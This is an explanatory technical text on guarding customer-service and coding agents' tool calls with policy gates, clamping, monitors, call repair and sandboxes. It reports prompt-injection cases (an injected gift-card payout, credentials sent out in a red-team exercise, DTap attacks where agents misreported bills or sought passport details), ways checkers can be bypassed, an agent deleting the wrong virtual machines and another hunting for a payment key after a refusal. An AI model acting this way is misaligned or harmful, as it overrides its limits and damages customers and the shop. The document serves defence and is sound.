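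A comparison with Progent supports this. When the largest Qwen model drafted Progent's task-specific policies, 36 of 1,390 conversations had a forbidden change, compared with 28 when there was no gate. The difference could be chance, and LeanGuard's rules defined which changes were forbidden. But most of the forbidden changes broke rules about the state of a record or the order of calls, which a policy drafted from the user's request can easily omit.

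The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in 14 areas. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard in seven of them, including telecom, travel, medicine and finance. *Direct* attacks come in the user's own message, and *indirect* ones in material that the agent reads. The gate allowed agents to read the customer's records and public data, but it gave them no authority to change anything:

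| | Without the gate | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The agents lost most of their ordinary work because so much of it involves a booking, a trade or an email. Of the 1,918 ordinary runs that succeeded only without the gate, 810 first failed on a change the agent had no authority to make. Another 992 were medical cases in which the gate refused to register the patient, so no later step could work. Excluding the medical cases, the share of tasks completed still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

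In travel, finance and legal work, no direct attack succeeded and the agents completed no ordinary tasks. A company could get much the same result by switching off every tool that changes something. In telecom, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at 75%, but those tasks rarely require a change. The test therefore shows that the gate enforces a read-only policy. It doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate a customer's genuine refund from an attacker's if the agent had authority to issue both. The percentages exclude runs that ended without a score, which were about 14% of those with the gate and 10% of those without it.

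### Asking a model to check

Code cannot easily determine whether a customer asked for a refund or only asked how refunds work. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which divides the checking between code and a second model. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the company's policy and writes three things for each tool that changes records: a function that checks the facts in earlier tool results, a list of yes/no questions about the conversation, and a rule that combines the answers. For a cancellation, one question is whether the user requested it.

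Kev-27B, the model that answers the questions, outputs a probability for each permitted answer rather than text, and it answers all the questions in a single pass. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 0.05, which keeps false alarms rare. The estimated cost was at most 0.2 cents per task, roughly a tenth of what GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 cost in the same role.

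To separate the contributions of the parts, the researchers ran a GPT-4.1 agent once on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Sending back every change once, without checking it | 50.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. Each task is worth two percentage points, so the difference between code alone and both together is only two tasks. Results also varied by agent. Over three runs per task, four of six agents became more likely to succeed in all three, and two became less likely. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change for reconsideration helped as much as the full gate, so that agent's benefit may come from the chance to reconsider, whatever the checker decided.

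Kev-27B also checked 260 labeled airline tool calls. It caught 32 of the 101 bad ones and wrongly flagged two of the 159 good ones. It is useful as an extra layer because it rarely flags good calls, but on its own it would let through about two thirds of the bad ones.

JevAct sends a call back at most twice, and the agent's next attempt then goes through unchecked. This limit avoids the endless loops that Reddy and colleagues saw, but an agent that kept requesting a forbidden refund would get it on the third try. The shop could use a model's answers to decide when to send a call back for revision, while code enforces the budget. It would also have to test the checker against prompt injection, because Kev-27B reads the same conversation and tool results as the agent, and the JevAct tests contained no attacks.

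### A valid call for the wrong purpose

In that test, the compiled questions missed 42 of the 101 bad airline calls. The questions covered the airline's policy, but these calls were wrong because they didn't match what the customer had asked for. Nobody had attacked the agent, but an attacker can try to make it produce the same kind of call, with the right format, a reasonable amount and a purpose the user never had.

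In a retail example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer exchanges an item, and text hidden in a tool result tells the agent to settle the price difference with the attacker's gift card. The call is well formed, but LeanGuard denies it because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange on those terms.

Whether a similar check would help the shop depends on what the hijacked agent does:

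| What the injected text causes | Can records catch it? | Can consent catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A full refund to the dishonest buyer, where the shop owes nothing | Yes | Only a supervisor's, because the buyer would gladly confirm |
| A refund on a stranger's order | Yes, if the gate compares the order's owner with the customer in the conversation | Yes, if the confirmation shows the order |
| Money the shop owes, sent to the attacker's card | Yes, if the shop has a list of the customer's payment methods | Yes, if the confirmation shows the card |
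| A refund the shop owes, when the customer wanted a replacement | No, unless the shop recorded her choice | Yes |
| A false statement to the customer | No | No |

Asking someone to confirm a call helps only if that person would lose from the call and can see what the tool will really do. In the first row the attacker is the customer, so asking the customer to confirm adds nothing. The host should build the confirmation message from the call's actual arguments, because a hijacked agent that writes the message itself can describe a harmless refund and send a different one.

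In the last row, the harm is in the agent's reply, so the gate has no harmful call to block. Of the DTap attacks, 289 still succeeded against LeanGuard. It allowed no call that changed anything in any of them, and no call at all in 158. The agents did harm by, for example, misreporting a bill or asking for passport details under a false pretext.

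## Rejecting, clamping or rewriting a call that breaks a rule

When the gate finds that a $70 refund would exceed the day's budget, the host can reject the call, reduce the refund to the $40 that is left, or rewrite the call as something else, such as a request to a supervisor. All three keep the shop within its budget, but the customer ends the day with nothing, $40 or perhaps the full $70.

### Clamping and the nearest permitted call

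Clamping takes two comparisons:

> clamp(x, low, high) = min(max(x, low), high)

The inner comparison raises x to `low` if it is too small, and the outer one reduces the result to `high` if it is too large. For the shop, `low` is 1 cent and `high` is what remains of the budget, 10000 − 6000 = 4000 cents:

> min(max(7000, 1), 4000) = min(7000, 4000) = 4000

A refund of 2500 cents comes out unchanged.

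The formula works only if at least one value is permitted. Once the agent has spent the whole budget, `high` is 0, which is below `low`, and the formula returns 0. With the comparisons in the other order, `max(min(x, high), low)`, the result is 1, so the agent could keep making one-cent payments after the budget is spent. The code should refuse the call whenever `high` is below `low`.

In its general form, clamping replaces a call with the nearest permitted one. If a is the call the agent proposed and P is the set of calls the policy permits, the host runs

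> a′ = the call in P for which the distance d(a, a′) is smallest

When only one number can change and P is a range, this gives the same answer as the formula above. With two arguments, the answer depends on how d defines distance. Suppose the shop could also refund in store credit, which does not count towards the budget. The gate could then change $70 in cash to $40 in cash or to $70 in store credit. Whoever writes d makes that choice for all customers, although one who shops there every week might prefer the credit and one who is angry about her broken order would probably want the cash.

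### What the customer, the ledger and the agent have on record

Suppose the host clamps the refund and the payment provider sends $40. What happens next depends on whether the host tells the agent:

| | The host reports the change | The host returns only "success" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Knows that $40 went out and $30 is outstanding | Concludes that $70 went out and the matter is settled |
| Customer | Hears that she will get $40 now and is still owed $30 | Hears that she will get $70, then finds $40 on her statement |
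| Ledger | Shows a $40 refund | Shows $40 if the entry comes from the payment, or $70 if the host logged the model's call before changing it |

The worst outcome is a ledger that shows $70. When the customer complains, the records rule finds that the shop owes her nothing more on the order, so the gate blocks the $30 that the shop does owe. The host should therefore write the ledger from the provider's confirmation and return both amounts to the agent:

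```json
{"status": "partly_done",
 "requested_cents": 7000,
 "refunded_cents": 4000,
 "still_owed_cents": 3000}
```

Claude Code also lets a hook replace a tool's output after the tool runs. Anthropic warns that removing error details the model needs can lead it to proceed on a false assumption. Returning only "success" after clamping a call misleads the agent in the same way.

An agent that learns of the missing $30 may ask for it. If the gate keeps a running total, it refuses the request because the budget is used up. If the developer instead set a limit of $40 per refund, with no total, the agent's first call pays $40, its second pays $30, and the day's refunds reach $130. A payment can be split this way without an attacker, because a report of partial success encourages the model to request the rest.

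The host also has to reserve the $40 as it clamps, or two conversations could each pay it out.

### When a smaller value is still useful

Suppose the shop adds a `search_orders` tool limited to 100 results, and the agent asks for 5,000 orders. The host returns 100 correct results, the agent can ask for the next page, and there is nothing to undo. The host should still report how many orders matched. Otherwise, if a manager asks how many parcels arrived late, an agent that counts the results will answer 100 when the true figure might be 2,340.

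Other arguments have no useful "nearest" value:

- **An invoice.** Paying $40 of a $70 invoice leaves it open and may bring a late fee.
- **A recipient.** The permitted address with the closest spelling may belong to a different customer.
- **A path.** If the agent tries to save a file outside its folder, the host could save it inside under the same name. The program that needs the file then won't find it, and the host may overwrite another file.

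Deletion is worse still. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that could not find three virtual machines, and deleted three others, had chosen its own substitutes.

In many programs a timeout of 0 means no timeout, so a clamp that lowers the value to 0 removes the limit.

### Monitors that stop a program and monitors that edit it

A theory of program monitors explains what such changes can guarantee. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe a monitor as a machine that receives the actions a program wants to take and outputs the actions that actually happen. Earlier theory had covered monitors that can only stop the program. Ligatti and his co-authors added three that can do more:

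| Monitor | Powers | What it could do in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program | End the conversation at the $70 refund |
| Suppression automaton | Stop the program or drop single actions | Drop the refund and let the agent continue |
| Insertion automaton | Stop the program or add actions | Add a missing order lookup before a refund |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Drop the $70 refund and add one for $40 |

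An ordinary refusal is a suppression, except that the agent also receives a message. Clamping is an edit because it drops one action and inserts another.

A monitor can only insert actions it can produce. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a password or secret key the monitor doesn't have. In the shop, the gate can look up an order on the agent's behalf, but it can't supply the customer's consent.

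They judge a monitor by two conditions. Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program proposes and σ′ the sequence that the monitor outputs:

> **Soundness:** σ′ always satisfies the policy.
>
> **Transparency:** if σ already satisfies the policy, σ′ has the same meaning as σ.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks every action satisfies it. Transparency rules that monitor out by protecting permitted behaviour.

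When σ breaks the policy, however, the two conditions require only that the result be permitted. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, discovered how much freedom this leaves a monitor when they tried to verify an example by Ligatti et al., in which shoppers at a market must pay for the apples they take. The example included one monitor, and Bielova and Massacci built another by following the general proof in the same work.

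Both monitors let a proper sale through. Then a shopper takes one apple, browses without paying, and later pays for two more and takes them. The example's monitor warns about the unpaid apple and completes the sale of the other two. The monitor built from the proof outputs nothing, so it suppresses the paid purchase too.

The shop has the same freedom. A gate is sound and transparent whether it changes every over-budget refund to one cent, to $40 or to nothing. Later researchers added conditions for bad sequences, such as keeping the output close to what the program proposed, but someone again has to define "close".

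The monitor built from the proof holds actions back until they form a complete, permitted sequence. This would not suit an agent, which waits for each result before it writes the next call. For interactive programs, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard called precise enforcement, in which the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next one. Bielova and Massacci recount that, by this standard, an edit automaton can enforce no more policies than a monitor that only stops the program. Clamping therefore changes what the customer gets when the agent breaks a rule, but it doesn't let the shop enforce any rule that it couldn't enforce by refusing calls.

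An editing monitor also needs an instruction for every action it may receive. The monitor in the market example halts when it has no instruction for an action. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which the monitor instead stops intervening permanently and allows every later action. A gate built that way would stop limiting refunds after the first call it had no instruction for.

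### Replacement, projection and masking

Engineers face a similar choice when they train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trying actions. The program will sometimes propose an unsafe movement. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the responses into three methods:

- **Replacement** swaps the unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The safe action may be a random choice or a standard fallback. In the shop, every over-budget refund could become a request to a supervisor.
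- **Projection** swaps it for the closest safe action, as clamping does.
- **Masking** lets the program choose only among safe actions. Withholding a tool from the agent is a simple form of masking, and so is constrained generation.

They write projection as an optimisation problem:

> ã = argmin dist(a, â) over all â for which φ(s, â) = 1

Here a is the proposed action, s is the current state, and φ is a safety check that returns 1 for actions it can verify as safe. The check may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

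Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, so projection gained no advantage there from choosing the closest safe action. This result may not carry over to tool calls, because a drone's controller can correct itself a moment later, while a payment happens once. They also warn that projection may have no meaningful distance to use when actions are separate choices rather than points on a scale. That warning applies to tool calls, since recipients, file paths and tool names are all separate choices.

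### Narrowing a query without notice

Databases have long been able to rewrite queries without telling the user. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator can set a rule limiting which rows of a table each user may see, and PostgreSQL adds that rule to the user's queries as a filter. If the support agent may see only European orders and asks how many parcels arrived late, the query succeeds and returns the European figure, with no sign that it was filtered.

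Database researchers call silently limiting a query's results to the rows a user may see the Truman model, after the film whose hero doesn't know that his town is a television set. Under the alternative, the database runs the query unchanged if the user may see everything it needs, and otherwise refuses it. PostgreSQL's `row_security = off` setting raises an error instead of filtering. PostgreSQL's backup program uses that setting by default so that a backup fails rather than leaving out rows unnoticed.

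Agents need the same protection when an answer depends on rows they cannot see. A filtered list of orders still contains real orders, but a total or average computed from filtered rows is wrong for the question asked. The risk is greatest when the agent acts because it found no record. If it checks a payment for disputes and the filter hides one, it may refund money that the bank is already returning.

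### Giving the agent a reason

An agent may be able to correct a call that the host refuses. Sankar and colleagues tested how much an explanation helps by running two versions of LeanGuard, their gate with machine-checked rules, on the simulated customer-service tasks. One version returned only a notice that the call had not run. The other named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

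Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks under each version. When the gate gave reasons, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The model with two billion parameters went from about 1.9 attempts at each denied action to 1.4. Agents also more often met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. This happened 48 times instead of 34, or for 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

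The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9% when denials came with reasons, which could be chance. It rose for four of the five models and fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The reasons probably did not cause that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model completed only in the run with bare denials, it received no denials in the run with reasons and so never saw a reason.

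After recovering from a denial, agents completed about three quarters of their tasks under both versions. When they did not recover, they completed about 35%. Reasons therefore helped by producing more recoveries, though even with reasons, agents recovered from fewer than one denial in ten.

Sankar and colleagues also sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what the agent would have needed to do:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
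|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| No call, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| No call, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Changing a value could have helped in only 252 cases, about one in six. Clamping could not have fixed the other calls, so a host would still have to refuse them and explain why.

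A useful reason gives the agent something permitted to do next. Otherwise it may look for a way round, as the support agent did when it went searching for the payment key. For the $70 refund, the host might return this:

```json
{"status": "refused",
 "rule": "daily_refund_budget",
 "requested_cents": 7000,
 "available_cents": 4000,
 "next_step": "Ask the customer whether she wants 4000 now,
               or ask a supervisor to approve 7000."}
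```

If an attacker controls the agent, an explanation that states the limit helps them choose how much to ask for next. Here the budget still caps the damage at $40. For rules meant to detect fraud, the shop might prefer to return only a reference number and alert a person.

### Searching for a permitted edit

Because LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a program can also look for a fix without the model. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, with the same figures as the shop's, an account has spent 60 units of its 100-unit budget, so a proposed payment of 70 can be reduced to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

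Their search program works through a list of up to 32 possible edits, ordered by preference. It returns the first one for which Lean can prove two statements:

> The policy permits the edited call.
>
> The edit is among those that count as preserving the user's intent.

The search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252 denials that a different value might have fixed, taking a median of 2 milliseconds. It did best where the policy leaves one obvious choice, finding edits for 64 of 65 denied returns. It found edits for only 18 of 52 denied flight changes and none of 38 denied bookings.

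The proof shows that the policy permits the edit, but the customer may still not want it. Someone has to write the condition about intent, and Lean checks only what that person wrote. In the 64 returns, the edit sent the money to the order's original payment method. In the 18 flight changes, it charged the customer's card instead of her travel certificate. She may well have offered the certificate to avoid paying by card, so the edit could spend money she had not agreed to spend.

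The search ran on recordings of finished conversations, so the agents never received these edits. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66. This suggests that many of the edits were right, though an agent that finds the right correction may also be handling the rest of the task better. A host could use such a search more cautiously by including the edit in its refusal as a suggestion and letting the agent ask the customer.

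### Repairing a damaged call

Some calls break a rule only because the model wrote them badly. *ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to repair these calls. The researchers damaged valid tool calls, for example by deleting a required field or changing a value's type, then asked a model to restore each one.

ContractRL works in small steps:

1. Ordinary code checks the damaged call and reports the type of error and the field where it occurred.
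2. The model writes a *patch*, a short list of changes such as replacing one date, or gives up.
3. A mask rejects any patch that touches a protected field or makes more than two changes.
4. The code applies the patch and checks the result. If the call is still invalid, the model gets one more attempt.
5. The tool runs only if the call passes.

In the main comparison, every method received the same information about each error. A repair counted as correct if the call then had the intended effect in a test environment. The test used 192 cases and repeated them five times:

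| Method | Correct repairs | Unrelated fields changed per 100 calls | Average length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 1.7 | 34 |
| A simpler patching model | 90.8% | 4.9 | 45 |
| Writing the whole call again | 91.5% | 18.8 | 137 |
| Writing it again under a schema constraint | 88.8% | 17.4 | 146 |

The methods differ much more in how many unrelated changes they make than in how many errors they repair correctly. If the shop's agent has to fix a badly written date, it should not also be able to change the amount.

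In a separate comparison, 99.0% of calls written under a schema constraint had the right form, but only 86.6% had the right effect. A host that retries until the schema check passes may therefore accept a well-formed call that does the wrong thing.

Hu and colleagues also varied the error report. With the full report, 93.2% of repairs were correct. This fell to 82.4% with only the type of error, 80.0% with a message in ordinary language and 78.2% with only the location. It was 77.9% when the report pointed to the wrong field and 6.8% with no report. The repairing models were small and fine-tuned for this format, so a large general model's accuracy might fall less with a message in ordinary language, but the host's reason would still need to name the right field.

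The complete ContractRL system let no unsafe calls reach the tools, but 26 got through when the mask was removed, and seven when the model could not give up or retry. Repair also became less reliable as the damage grew. ContractRL was right in 95.0% of cases with one damaged field, but in only 79.4% of cases with several damaged fields or an ambiguous report.

All of these damaged calls were originally correct, so there was always a right answer to restore. The $70 refund is exactly the call the agent intended, but it exceeds the budget, so there is no earlier correct call to recover.

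### What silent repair hides

A host can also silently fix small errors, such as a stray field or an outdated field name. In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) suspects that such fixes have made some models worse at calling tools, even though they seem harmless.

Ronacher was investigating failures in Pi, a host for coding agents. Pi's editing tool accepts a list of changes, each with the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, then among Anthropic's newer models, sometimes added fields that do not exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`. Anthropic's older models did not make this mistake. Pi rejected the invalid calls and prompted the model to retry, although the old and new text were correct in the ones Ronacher inspected.

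Ronacher could not reproduce the failure with a fresh request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved that rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which constrains generation to the schema, eliminated the failures in his runs.

He hypothesizes that training is the cause. He found in the program code Anthropic distributes that Claude Code accepts several old names for the same field, corrects some wrong types and drops unknown fields, mostly silently. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar host, a slightly malformed call would still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would do little to teach the model the exact schema. The same kind of call would then cause errors in a host with a stricter tool.

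Ronacher can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and he measured the failure rate in a single user's session. But his idea fits a result from robotics. Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when the program lost some reward each time the safety check intervened, a penalty that silent repair doesn't impose.

A company that repairs calls from a vendor's model does not change the model unless the recordings later become training data, but it can hide problems from its own developers. If the host silently fixes one call in five, nobody sees a failure until an update to the host removes the fix. The host should therefore log and count every repair.

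Dropping an unknown field can also change what a call means. Suppose the model writes this:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1042", "amount_cents": 7000,
 "hold_until_returned": true}
```

A model might call a refund tool with a field meant to delay payment until the customer has sent the goods back, even though the tool has no such field. If the host drops the field and runs the rest of the call, it pays the customer immediately. For a high-impact tool, the host should reject the call and list the fields that the tool accepts.

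### Checking the changed call again

Changing a call to satisfy one rule can break another. Suppose an agent requests a $70 refund, which is the amount the shop owes, but only $40 remains in today's refund budget. Clamping the refund to $40 satisfies the budget rule but breaks the rule that a refund must match the amount owed in the shop's records. No refund today can satisfy both rules, so a host that clamps the amount without rechecking the call would pay the wrong sum.

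The host should send a changed call through every check again, from normalisation onwards. If the new call fails, the host should refuse it rather than change it again, because two rules could otherwise keep undoing each other's changes forever. The host should also get any required approval again for the changed call.

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a classifier reviews tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A `PreToolUse` hook can change a call's arguments by returning `updatedInput`, but Anthropic explains that the server has by then reviewed only the model's original arguments. Claude Code can therefore deny the changed call if the hook makes no permission decision of its own.

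In terminal and VS Code sessions with a direct connection to Anthropic's servers, the model can then issue the changed call itself, and the server reviews it. If the model repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook runs again. The hook can still deny the call or send it to the user, but Claude Code ignores any further change, so the arguments that run are the ones the server reviewed.

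As an exception, a hook that runs a script can change shell commands and file edits in the same sessions without triggering this denial. The denial can still appear if a hook changed an earlier call in the same response, or if the command asks to run outside the sandbox. Because shell commands can do so much damage, such a hook should check the command it returns as well as the one it received.

Rewriting can also fail to take effect. If a hook's matcher covers only Bash, the hook can still deny shell commands that the model starts through the Monitor tool, but Claude Code ignores its `updatedInput` for them, so a limit enforced by rewriting commands would not apply.

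### Choosing a response

Clamping suits only a narrow range of calls, mostly limits on how much the agent reads at once. For the rest, the host has to refuse or ask:

| Situation | Response | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The call names the right thing in a different form | Normalise | `a-1042` becomes `A-1042` |
| The value is over a limit, a partial result is useful and nothing needs undoing | Clamp and report | A search for 5,000 orders returns 100 and the number of matches |
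| The call is ambiguous or badly formed, and the agent can correct it | Reject with a reason that names the field | The amount is the text `"70.00"` |
| An earlier step is missing | Reject with a reason that names the step | The agent has not looked up the order |
| The policy forbids the action | Reject with a reason and offer no substitute | The order belongs to another customer |
| The gate cannot read the facts it needs | Reject, and report the fault to the developers | The database that holds the day's total is down |
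| Several permitted actions would have different effects on the customer | Ask the customer | She can have $40 now or wait for the full $70 |
| The action needs authority that the agent lacks | Ask a supervisor | The $70 refund needs a larger budget today |

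## Sandboxing the tools that run code

A refund has two arguments, and the gate can check both. `run_command` is much harder to check. Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent how many parcels arrived late in July. The agent writes a short program, `late.py`, to count them, and runs this command:

```text
python3 late.py exports/july.csv
```

The command that runs `late.py` would look the same if the program also deleted last year's orders. The gate could also read the file, but the program may load other code or behave differently depending on its data.

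It is also impossible to build a checker that can always tell whether a program will connect to the internet. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If such a checker existed, someone could take any calculation, add a last line that makes a connection, and use the checker to find out whether the calculation finishes.

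A checker can reject every program it cannot analyse, as ShellPlan does with shell commands, but it would then reject much of the code that agents write. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that once a command starts another program, the host cannot observe or control what that program does, and that attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

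A sandbox limits the program's effects instead. The kernel can refuse requests from `late.py` to open a file or a connection, whatever the script contains, and the same limits apply to any program it starts.

### A sandbox for `run_command`

For the parcel count, the shop could use these settings, written here in plain notation:

```text
files      read /usr, /lib and /job/input; write /job/output
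network    none
secrets    none, and no inherited environment variables
limits     60 seconds, 512 MB of memory, 20 processes
output     one whole number, which the host checks
```

The host copies `july.csv` into `/job/input` before the command starts, so the program never touches the original.

The rules on writing files matter most, because a program outside the sandbox may later run what the agent wrote. NVIDIA gives the example of a shell's startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Some files inside the agent's working folder, or *workspace*, are just as risky. For example, an agent's settings can define hooks and tool servers, which often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore advises that only a person should edit those settings, by hand.

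Read access is harder to restrict. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex lets commands read most of the machine because compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project. OpenAI concedes that this can expose files containing API keys. The shop's agent only has to count parcels, so it can be limited to reading a short list of folders.

File and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys if there were no network limits, or escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limits.

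Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 that showed why such limits have to work without the model's cooperation. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect. A rule against reading the credentials file or connecting to unknown addresses would have stopped it.

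If a job needs the network, the host can route its connections through a proxy that allows only listed addresses. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the name of the requested site and does not read encrypted traffic. Allowing a code-hosting site therefore allows every project on it. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can apply narrower rules, but programs in the sandbox must trust its certificate. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers a program can use to look up site names, because it can leak data through the lookups.

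A new process normally inherits environment variables from the process that started it, and these often contain credentials such as keys. Claude Code's sandbox passes these variables on by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, so the user has to exclude the secret ones.

When a command needs a credential, a program outside the sandbox can hold it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for Claude Code on the web. Code in the sandbox gets a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch of the project, and then attaches the real GitHub token. The check matters as much as hiding the token. If a proxy attached the shop's payment key to every request, the agent could not steal the key but could still send $70 with it.

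Limits on time, memory and processes protect the rest of the server. An endless loop in `late.py` could otherwise slow down the website where customers place orders. On Linux, *control groups* let the kernel enforce such limits on a whole set of processes. The host should also delete the sandbox when the job ends. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate credentials and code from earlier work.

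Finally, the shop has to decide what may leave the sandbox and which people or programs will act on it. If `late.py` produced a spreadsheet, the manager's spreadsheet program might evaluate a formula hidden in a cell, using the manager's access. The manager only asked for a count, so the host can accept one whole number and discard everything else.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

On Linux, a host can restrict a process in several ways. *Landlock* limits the files a process can reach and, in newer versions, the network ports it can connect to. *Seccomp* filters the requests a process makes to the kernel. *Namespaces* give a process its own view of the machine, with separate lists of files, processes and network connections. On macOS, *Seatbelt* enforces a written profile of permitted actions.

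A *container* combines namespaces and resource limits with an image, which holds the files a program needs. The container still uses the host's kernel. *gVisor* adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests. A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own complete kernel.

*WebAssembly* is a format for compiled programs. A program called a runtime executes them, and they can open a file only through functions the runtime provides.

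Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give the approximate start times in this table. They benchmarked only their own system, Sandlock, and the container software Docker, so the other times are rougher:

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Cost | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and usually the installed programs | 6 ms to start with Sandlock, 30 ms with similar tools | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel |
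| Container | The kernel | 300 ms, and an image to maintain | The whole machine, if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a second one | 200 ms, and some programs run slowly or fail | The host's kernel, once an attacker has got past gVisor |
| WebAssembly | The process that contains the runtime | Developers must compile programs for it | That process, with its files and secrets |
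| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms with Firecracker, and memory for a second kernel | The host, if the flaw is in the virtual-machine software |

NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel because agents run arbitrary code, which can directly attack a flaw in a shared kernel. It prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but says gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) also ranks microVMs above containers, but argues that a comparison with Seatbelt depends on which attacks one expects.

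Start-up time rarely determines which sandbox to use. An agent that starts a new container for each of 30 short commands waits about nine seconds in total, while one that keeps a microVM for the whole job waits only once, for a tenth of a second.

The choice of sandbox also depends on who uses the agent. Anthropic runs code from its chat product in gVisor containers on its own servers. Claude Code, which developers run on their own machines, uses operating-system restrictions. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect its users to judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork originally stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the agent's main loop outside and leaving only code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

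### Kernel rules and a supervisor in Sandlock

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that run many short commands on a developer's Linux machine. It needs no administrator rights, and it divides the work between the kernel and a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox:

1. Before the command starts, Sandlock converts the fixed rules, such as which folders it may write to, into Landlock and seccomp rules. The kernel enforces these alone.
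2. Some decisions depend on values that appear only while the program runs, such as the address it wants to contact. In these cases the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor allows the operation, denies it or carries it out on the program's behalf.
4. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. It also refuses to run on a kernel too old to support the Landlock rules it needs.

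Sandlock's supervisor makes some connections itself to close a time-of-check gap. If it checked an address and then let the program continue, the kernel would read the address again from the program's memory, and another part of the program could have changed it after the check. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and connects to that.

A developer can also tighten the rules while a job runs. The shop might let a job download a library and then cut off the network just before `late.py` starts. Sandlock can pass the developer's code the name and arguments of each new program so that the code can recognise that moment. The protection comes from removing the network. Wang and Zheng warn that the name is only a signal, because a hostile program can call itself anything.

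Sandlock can split a job into stages with different limits. One stage could read customer records without a network connection and pass its results to a second stage that has a connection but cannot open the records. The first stage could still pass along a customer's address, so the host has to check the data passed between stages.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command on a six-core workstation, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Wang and Zheng ran Redis, a database server, with Sandlock's default fixed rules. Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its speed without a sandbox.

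Operations that involve the supervisor take longer. Sending a short message and receiving a reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra time is negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a program that exchanges millions of small messages would run noticeably slower.

Wang and Zheng checked ten ordinary cases, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to a permitted address, and Sandlock handled all ten correctly. These checks show that the rules work, but not that they would withstand a skilled attacker. Sandlock does not protect against flaws in the kernel, and its memory limit counts only memory a program requests in certain ways. Wang and Zheng recommend using control groups to guard against programs that deliberately exhaust memory, and microVMs where hostile customers share a machine.

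### Undoing file changes

Sandlock can also hold back a program's file changes until the host decides what to do with them. It uses *copy-on-write*, which leaves the original files untouched and saves every change in a separate layer. The program reads the two together, so its changes appear to have taken effect. When it finishes, the host has three choices:

- **Commit** merges the changes into the real files.
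- **Abort** discards them.
- **Keep** leaves them in the separate layer for someone to inspect.

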